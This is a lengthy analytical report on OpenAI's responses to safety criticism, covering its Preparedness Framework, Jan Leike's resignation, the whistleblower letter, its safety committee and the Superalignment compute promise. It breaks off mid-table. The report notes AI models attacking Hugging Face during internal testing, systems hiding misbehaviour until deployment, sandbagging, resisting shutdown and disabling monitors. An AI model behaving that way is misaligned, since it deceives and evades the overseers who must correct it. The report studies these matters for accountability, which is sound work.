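# How OpenAI has answered critics of its safety practices

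## OpenAI's safety rules and the people who answer for them

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. Since May 2024, journalists, legislators, watchdog groups, a state attorney general and its own researchers have accused it of neglecting safety. It has answered in executives' posts, formal letters, comments to the press and revised policies. Much of the argument concerns the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they need.

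OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary so that it could work on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has controlled the business throughout. On 28 October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors and at the time held 26 percent of its shares, worth about $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions before they allowed the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts twenty concessions and gives the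 highest rank to the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's revenue had grown to a rate of more than $40 billion a year and the company was heading for a stock-market listing. A charity that turns into a company of that size raises the question of whether its charitable or commercial purpose comes first when the two conflict. OpenAI has answered largely by publishing commitments about what it will test before a release and what it will do if a test comes out badly. Anyone can compare these commitments with what the company did next.

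### What the Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In August 2026 it explained that it had wanted a guide for spotting dangerous progress and planning a response, and that no model at the time was close to the levels it worried about. The version in force through most of the disputes, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025, and critics argue over whether it weakened the earlier wording. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Other company policies cover chatbots that lie to customers or give teenagers bad advice.

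OpenAI closely follows three abilities, which it calls Tracked Categories: helping with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. To get on the list, a danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI promises to study five other abilities, called Research Categories, without setting fixed thresholds for them. These include sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a safety test, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown.

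Each tracked ability has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

| Tracked Category | High capability | Critical capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, produces a biological threat with no human intervention |
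| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career research engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

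A model that reaches High generally needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and strong security while OpenAI develops it. For biology, the rules focus on theft and misuse by customers. For cyberattack, OpenAI adds protection against the model misbehaving when the company uses it widely in-house, since a model that is good at hacking could disable the monitoring meant to catch it. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

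At the Critical level, the duty to have safeguards starts during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In April 2025 the company had not yet specified adequate safeguards for that level, so it wrote that it would halt further development until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model High for cyberattack, but on 7 August 2026 it decided that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. By 1 September it had confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it placed at that level.

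### Who tests, who advises and who decides

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI gave the practical work to a Preparedness team, which ran the tests and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to one head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects.

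OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff run these tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or trials by human experts, may follow. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do and reserves the right to judge by all the evidence, not just the scores. Staff then put the findings into a Capabilities Report.

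That report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deep dive first. If it has, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones.

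The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI explicitly says that its leadership can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, so Sam Altman or his delegate chooses the people who might advise him to hold a model back.

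The outside check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision. Since the 2025 restructuring, the committee has belonged to the Foundation, and it can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. So the committee does use its power, but the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff for this work.

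Independent testers have a smaller place in the framework. OpenAI commits to bring them in when it decides a release warrants it and "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a further step, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, carried out assessments from inside the company.

### System cards

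A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, and it is the public's main view of the process above. For major releases, OpenAI has promised to disclose which tests it ran, how the model performed in each Tracked Category and why it decided to release the model. If the model is beyond High, OpenAI has also promised to describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety.

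OpenAI's system cards have grown to cover much more than dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers refusals, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, medical answers, invented facts and deception of users. Its Preparedness chapter starts on page 71, and it also has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had separate pages for the tests behind its High and Critical assessments. OpenAI writes the cards for its own models, chooses most of the tests and decides when to publish. A card is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI is prepared to state in public than of what a sceptical examiner would have found.

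### Who speaks for the company

Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, often reply to critics in posts under their own names. OpenAI listed Jason Kwon as chief strategy officer in October 2025. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July 2026, in the middle of that year's disputes, and by mid-August a spokesperson was naming Saachi Jain as head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Other executives also speak for the company. For example, the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at a press briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many press comments come from unnamed spokespeople, and many policy posts list only "OpenAI" as the author.

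These statements deserve different amounts of weight. An executive's post is quick and personal. It shows what the leadership felt it had to say that day, and it seldom comes with documents. A press comment is usually a sentence or two, chosen by the company and cut by a journalist, and it tends to address the exact wording of the headline. The spokesperson's denial about the Preparedness team, for example, rejected the word "disbanded" but did not dispute the reported arrangement. A letter to legislators deserves more weight because it replies to written questions, so readers can check which ones went unanswered.

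Legally required documents carry the most weight because a false one can cost the company money. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, which can be part of a system card. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. The ban covers statements of any kind, so in principle a social media post could violate it. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, an exception that lawmakers added while the bill was in progress, according to a California Assembly analysis. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, or less than 15 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion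 a year.

Most critics quote the Preparedness Framework, but the legal duty applies to a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the gravest risks, with the newer document applying the relevant parts to regulators' demands. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which is lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers manipulation, which the 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. It is looser on outside experts, whose input the company "may" seek. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore a public commitment, and a breach of it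 is harder to punish.

### Four labels for a reply

A company can respond to a charge by conceding it, denying it, answering part of it, or leaving it unanswered. Suppose a newspaper reports that a ferry company promised monthly lifeboat drills and skipped the ones in March and April. If the company replies "we missed both", it concedes the charge, and if it replies "we held both", it denies it. "We held the one in March" answers only part of the charge because it doesn't address April. "Passenger safety is our highest priority" leaves the charge unanswered, even if the company means it.

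None of these replies settles whether the crew drilled. The ship's log may prove the denial false, and the company that spoke of its priorities may have held every drill but been advised by a lawyer to keep quiet. Anyone can label a reply by comparing its words with those of the charge, but finding out whether the charge is true requires records, and most of OpenAI's stay inside the company until a court, a leak or an outside evaluator brings some of them out. A reader who confuses the two judgements will mistake a firm denial for a refutation, or a vague reply for a confession.

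### The exchanges by date

- May 2024: Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than people, resigns and criticises its priorities; Altman and Brockman reply.
- July 2024: Five US senators question OpenAI about its safety commitments, and the company answers by letter.
- April 2025: OpenAI revises the Preparedness Framework amid criticism of its testing times and of what the new version leaves out.
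- February 2026: OpenAI releases the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and critics allege that it broke SB 53.
- July to November 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and faces months of questions about how it happened.

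## Jan Leike's charges and Altman and Brockman's reply

Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. From July 2023 he also ran the company's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The team's job was to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team a share of the company's computing power. Both men resigned in mid-May 2024, days after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model. Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's brief dismissal of Altman the previous November, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike was more critical in a thread on X on 17 May.

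### Leike's thread

Leike opened his thread, which Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) reproduces, by calling leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, "because we urgently need to figure out how to steer and control" systems much smarter than people. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do that research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities" for quite some time, and they finally reached a "breaking point". He did not name the decision that led to it.

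Leike was more specific in other posts, which appear in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its "bandwidth" on getting ready for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), alignment and superalignment, confidentiality, and societal impact. He wrote that these problems were hard and that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". His team had spent months "sailing against the wind", he said, sometimes struggling for computing power, and its research kept getting harder. He wrote that OpenAI carried an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity, but that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

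Taken together, Leike's posts are an argument about timing. Nobody yet knows how to control a system that is smarter than the people checking its work. Finding out may take years and will require a lot of computing power. But a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to put its computers and best staff on the next release. If product work usually gets priority, the company will build such a system before it knows how to control it, however carefully it handles each launch.

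Leike was well placed to know how his own team's requests had fared, but he gave no figures, dates or documents, so outsiders could not check his account from the thread. His remark about culture is a judgement about "the past years", a longer period than the roughly ten months the Superalignment team existed.

Nobody disputed that OpenAI broke up the team when its leaders left, but people disagreed about what that meant. CNBC, relying on one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was moving some members to other teams. Silicon Republic cited a Bloomberg report that the company had folded the group into its wider research, and OpenAI told the press that it was redistributing the work.

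When OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness work in 2026, TNW set out a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers around a company. Colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget them, and the team's members may sit too far from the engineers who build the models. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a less flattering pattern, familiar from Meta, Google and Twitter, in which idealistic staff complain that their work has lost its funding, and the company dissolves their team and says safety is now everyone's job. The case for spreading researchers out is weak for the Superalignment team, which studied AI that did not exist yet, because engineers with a product to ship have little reason to take up that work.

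### What other insiders added

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024, widened the complaint from one team's resources to the public's ability to know about such problems. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of them while still working at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed the letter.

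The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do, how well the protections work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can check the companies, the signatories said, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements forbid employees to raise concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault. In their view, ordinary whistleblower law does not help much, because it protects people who report crimes, and many of the risks break no law. The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", of which OpenAI's nonprofit board was one, could hold the companies to account.

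They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism on matters of risk, and no retaliation through an employee's vested shares;
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent body;
- a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

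Platformer found the charges lacking in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise the letter, told *The New York Times* that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first there". He described only one concrete incident, in which some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signatories may have given so little detail because the agreements forbade them to say more. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence for the charges.

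William Saunders had worked on the Superalignment team and had signed the letter. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September that OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He thought the stakes were rising because OpenAI had announced o1 days earlier. He described it as the company's first system to show steps towards biological-weapons risk, since it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat. A company that tests hastily might miss the next such ability. He did not say which tests OpenAI had rushed.

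Saunders was much more precise about security. He said that during his three years at the company there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also supported Leike's account of the Superalignment team, saying that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". His account is first-hand but not fully independent of Leike's, since both men worked on that team. He told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. He blamed industry-wide incentives, and asked for outside testing before and after release and legal protection for employees who speak up.

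The May resignations did not end dissent over OpenAI's strategy of speed, though Axios had thought at the time that this was at least as likely as not. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by late August. That is one person's count, and some of them may have left for other reasons.

### Two posts in two days

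Altman replied on the day of the thread. He thanked Leike for his contributions to alignment research and "safety culture" and said he was sorry to lose him. "He's right we have a lot more to do," Altman wrote, adding that the company was committed to doing it and promising a longer post.

Brockman published that post on Saturday 18 May under both his and Altman's names. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints it in full and calls it long-winded and vague. That criticism is fair, though the post does contain an argument. Altman and Brockman began by thanking Leike and said they wanted to explain their overall strategy in light of the questions his departure had raised.

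They first pointed to OpenAI's record. They said the company had made the world more aware of what AGI could bring, good and bad, and had shown how much deep learning gains from scale. It had also been early in asking for international governance, they wrote, and had done some of the first work on testing AI for catastrophic dangers.

Altman and Brockman then wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time is not easy. They said OpenAI's staff had put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely and had since used lessons from deployment to keep improving its behaviour and the monitoring of abuse.

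Altman and Brockman then conceded that "the future is going to be harder than the past". Safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model, they wrote, and OpenAI had adopted the Preparedness Framework the year before to make this systematic. They expected people to move soon from exchanging text with a single model to using systems that take actions on their behalf. Delivering such systems safely would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise an AI whose work they cannot easily check) and care over what the systems are connected to during training. They did not know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases", and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

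In the last two paragraphs, Altman and Brockman wrote that because nobody can imagine every scenario in advance, OpenAI needed to learn quickly from results, test rigorously, think carefully at each stage, keep its security world-class, and bring safety and capabilities into harmony. It would continue its safety research "targeting different timescales" and its work with governments. They wrote that "there's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that "empirical understanding" could help to show the way.

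### The argument from deployment

Neowin took the ending to mean that safety testing works better on a real product in development than on a hypothetical super-AI. OpenAI calls its version of this idea iterative deployment. According to Axios, the company thought the best way to reach a safe future was to put the technology into many people's hands, so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws.

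Altman and Brockman only sketched the case for releasing models while they are weak, and it is stronger than their sketch. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison but gives the recipe when a user asks for it as a bedtime story. Fifty testers may never try that, but one of millions of users soon will. The company will find it in its logs, and the repair will protect later models too. A laboratory that kept its models private until it felt sure of them would miss hundreds of such faults, and would then have to discover them all at once in a far more powerful system, among people with no experience of it. Mistakes do less harm while the models are weak. As the models get stronger, the company also needs a way to measure how dangerous each one has become and the will to hold it back. The Preparedness Framework is supposed to provide the measurement, and Altman and Brockman promise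 the will in their sentence about release timelines.

This is a strong argument about failures that are frequent, visible and easy to repair. Axios mentioned critics who think AI's real dangers are discrimination, scams and lost jobs, and a company can learn a great deal about at least the first two by watching real use. Leike was worried about a different danger. Saunders told the senators that ordinary use might not reveal it, because a capable enough system could find new ways to manipulate its supervisors, or "hide misbehavior until deployed". If the first visible failure is a very large one, the company learns from it too late. Altman and Brockman partly acknowledged this when they listed scalable oversight among the problems that needed solving. The Superalignment team's job was to solve problems of that sort, but their post doesn't mention the team or its end.

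David Robinson made a related objection after the incidents of 2026. He had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and says he led the writing of its safety reports for major launches. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's account, Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale was growing as the systems became more capable. A defender of iterative deployment can accept recurring failures, since the company learns from small ones. Growth in their scale is harder to accept, because the method is only worthwhile while the failures stay small. OpenAI responded that it continued to improve its safety measures, a statement that does not answer Robinson's point.

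Even if the argument from deployment is entirely correct, it does not answer Leike's main complaint. A company can release its models step by step, learn from each release, and still give its long-term safety researchers too little computing power. In May 2024, Altman and Brockman discussed how to learn about AI but not who got the resources, which was also in dispute.

Altman and Brockman gave no example of a model that OpenAI had held back to support their promise to delay. Since then the chair of the board's safety committee has testified to two formal requests for delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward. The promise was therefore not empty, but the pause came after OpenAI's models had attacked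 another company and tests had suggested that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI has shown that it will stop for a danger it has already seen, but Leike wanted it to spend money and computing power on safety before such dangers appeared.

### Charge by charge

The table sets Leike's four charges beside the closest words in the two posts.

| Leike's charge | Closest words from Altman or Brockman | Label |
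|---|---|---|
| He and OpenAI's leaders disagreed over core priorities until they reached a breaking point | An offer to explain "our overall strategy", with no mention of the disagreement | Left unanswered |
| OpenAI spent too little effort on preparing for the next models and was not on course to be ready | "He's right we have a lot more to do"; "We need to keep elevating our safety work" | Partly answered |
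| His team struggled for computing power | None | Left unanswered |
| Safety culture and processes came second to products | "Rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step"; later releases would be "ok" | Partly answered |

Leike had complained that OpenAI put too little of its effort into safety and was on the wrong course. When Altman said "he's right", he agreed only that much work remained, which he could also have said about a generously funded programme.

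Altman and Brockman address some areas on Leike's list more fully than others. They cite the Preparedness Framework for preparedness, work on abuse of GPT-4 for monitoring, and talks with governments and other stakeholders for societal impact. On superalignment, they mention scalable oversight. They mention security only as something OpenAI needs to have. They say nothing about confidentiality, and nothing more specific about adversarial robustness than "rigorous testing".

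Altman praised Leike's contribution to OpenAI's safety culture, and neither he nor Brockman addressed whether products had come first. Axios thought they had countered the criticism that OpenAI was rushing products to market, but their statement was about future releases, whereas Leike was describing past years.

Altman and Brockman did not deny any of Leike's charges. That could mean he was right, but executives also have good reasons not to argue about budgets on X the day after losing a senior colleague.

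### OpenAI's answer to the open letter

In a two-sentence reply to the June letter, an OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company was proud of its record on providing "the most capable and safest" systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk. She agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said OpenAI would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Platformer reported that the company had also created a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

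The signatories wanted a guarantee that employees could take part in the debate. The hotline partly meets their proposal for an anonymous channel, though they had specified one that was verifiably anonymous and that reached regulators and an independent body. OpenAI had also said, after Vox reported on its exit agreements in May, that it was removing some of the harsher terms. The spokeswoman offered nothing on retaliation against staff who make confidential information public.

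More than two years later, OpenAI acted on the complaint that outsiders cannot see inside the company. Its November 2026 protocols for embedded assessors, the outside researchers who work within OpenAI, cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and the publication of findings. This gives staff someone independent to talk to, which they lacked in 2024. But OpenAI set up the arrangement itself, and in 2024 the signatories doubted that all AI companies would share such information voluntarily.

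### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, ten days after the joint post and before the open letter appeared, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science. Retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the full board, after which OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. In the 28 May announcement, OpenAI also said it had begun training its next frontier model.

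The obvious objection to the committee was that Altman would be judging his own decisions. Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that his role could attract scrutiny, given Leike's criticisms. Six of the nine original members worked for OpenAI: Altman and five of his subordinates. The committee also had no power beyond making recommendations.

The committee's charge was somewhat different from that of the team Altman had just dismantled, though Morris described them as the same. The Superalignment team did research, and a committee of directors and managers that meets to review safeguards cannot invent a method for controlling superhuman AI. Even a perfectly independent committee would therefore not have addressed Leike's complaint about his team's work. It was more relevant to his remark about safety processes.

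In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. The committee would oversee launches together with the full board and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The update does not mention Altman, but Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that he was no longer a member. OpenAI removed him without answering the objection to his seat.

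The committee would still depend on the company's leadership to brief it on safety tests. Kolter later testified that his requests for more data had held up releases, which suggests that the briefings were not always enough.

OpenAI published the update on 16 September, the day before Saunders testified. It listed measures including more staff for round-the-clock security and "expanded internal information segmentation", meaning tighter limits on what each employee can access. Such limits are the obvious remedy for the weakness Saunders described, that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. OpenAI presented the change as the next step in a programme that it said had already made it a leader in AI security, and did not mention past gaps.

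### How the argument changed in 2026

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president in July 2026. In August Brockman argued for building safety into model development. The joint post had expressed the same idea as "harmony of safety and capabilities", and the merger built it into the company's structure. Leike was not persuaded and, according to TNW, told the *Financial Times* that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products.

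Other parts of the 2024 argument did change. Altman and Brockman had set their safety bar at release, as if a model became dangerous mainly once customers could use it. But the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgent work "across all stages of the training process" on containment and on two items from Leike's list, monitoring and alignment.

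Six weeks later OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are under control, which aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, since new abilities keep emerging as models improve. It is still a long way from the company's position in May 2024, when it relied mainly on deployment to find faults and then repaired them, because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer before the work continues.

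In November OpenAI brought its approach together in one account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI now relies on four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, limits on what it can reach, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with people ready to step in. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert people. A model goes through three stages, research, internal use and public release, and must pass a safety review before each move to the next. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model.

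OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during the research stage, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection. This rule is more definite than Altman and Brockman's 2024 call for "thoughtfulness" about what models are connected to as they train.

OpenAI still learns by deployment in the middle stage, when employees use the model for real work before any public release. The company watches how the model behaves and uses its findings to help decide whether to release it. At this stage the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI describes the step as a large change in the risk.

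## The computing promise and the letter to five senators

OpenAI had already publicly promised a specific amount of computing power when Leike complained that his team had struggled for it. The promise appears in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post by Leike and Sutskever dated 5 July 2023. In it, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

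The plan needed a great deal of compute. When Filan (2023) interviewed Leike the same month for *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the strategy was to "turn compute into alignment". People can't reliably check the work of a system smarter than they are, so his team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher. The team would test whether it could trust this system, then run a huge number of copies and have them work out how to align their more capable successors. Leike expected to have perhaps 30 staff by the end of the year, but he thought the copies would amount to millions of virtual workers.

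Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent rather than 5 or 80. Leike replied that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but not so large that people would doubt OpenAI could keep the promise and still train leading models. He believed the commitment was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly larger than all the others combined.

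### What the promise could mean

OpenAI's announcement was ambiguous about who would get the compute. In the summary at the top, OpenAI introduced the new team and said it was dedicating the compute "to this effort", which sounds like the team's own work. Further down, it dedicated the compute to the problem, calling the team its "chief basic research bet" but saying it expected "many teams to contribute". A year later, the company read the promise much more broadly, as having always covered safety work across OpenAI.

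Leike supported the middle reading in 2023, when he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He said his team might develop a method and pass it to another team that was good at running things at scale, which would use most of the chips. Leike co-wrote the announcement, so his explanation carries weight, and it matches the more detailed of the two passages. The wide reading fits the text badly, because OpenAI wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias.

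People also disagreed about the amount. Leike told both interviewers that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023, plus everything it had ordered. That amount does not grow when the company buys more chips. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it bought more, Leike said it depended on how things went. His team might need much less, or it might have to ask for more. He was fairly optimistic that the team would get more if it had a good use for it.

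Many people took the promise to be larger than it was. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which could be taken to include chips the company had yet to buy. Wiblin said in his introduction that OpenAI was giving the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, though Leike corrected this later in the episode.

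OpenAI had not set the timing either. A source close to the team told Fortune that nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

### What the Superalignment team received

Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to a fifth, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra chips, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and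 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem began in the team's first days. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

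OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, so the charge was unanswered at that point.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity, and they probably sympathised with the team. But they agreed on the main point, and people who request chips know whether they got them. They were less able to know how much computing power other teams were using. Kahn's report is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI was failing to keep its promise, if the promise was to give the computing power to that team. If OpenAI had promised only to use it on the problem the team was working on, it could in principle have been doing so through other teams, or planning to do so later.

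In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that the team got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had its worst chips. Researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

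The profile also reports that when Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, it is strong evidence that OpenAI was not quietly meeting the promise through other teams or saving the compute for later, because either would have been an obvious reply. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", meaning it helped OpenAI keep staff who cared about safety.

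### A fifth of a total that keeps growing

"20 percent of the compute we've secured" and "20 percent of our compute" can be very different amounts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to do 100 units of work a year, and that its total then doubled every year. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 20 units. The table shows several ways of allocating those 20 units, with each year's share of the company's total in brackets.

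| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
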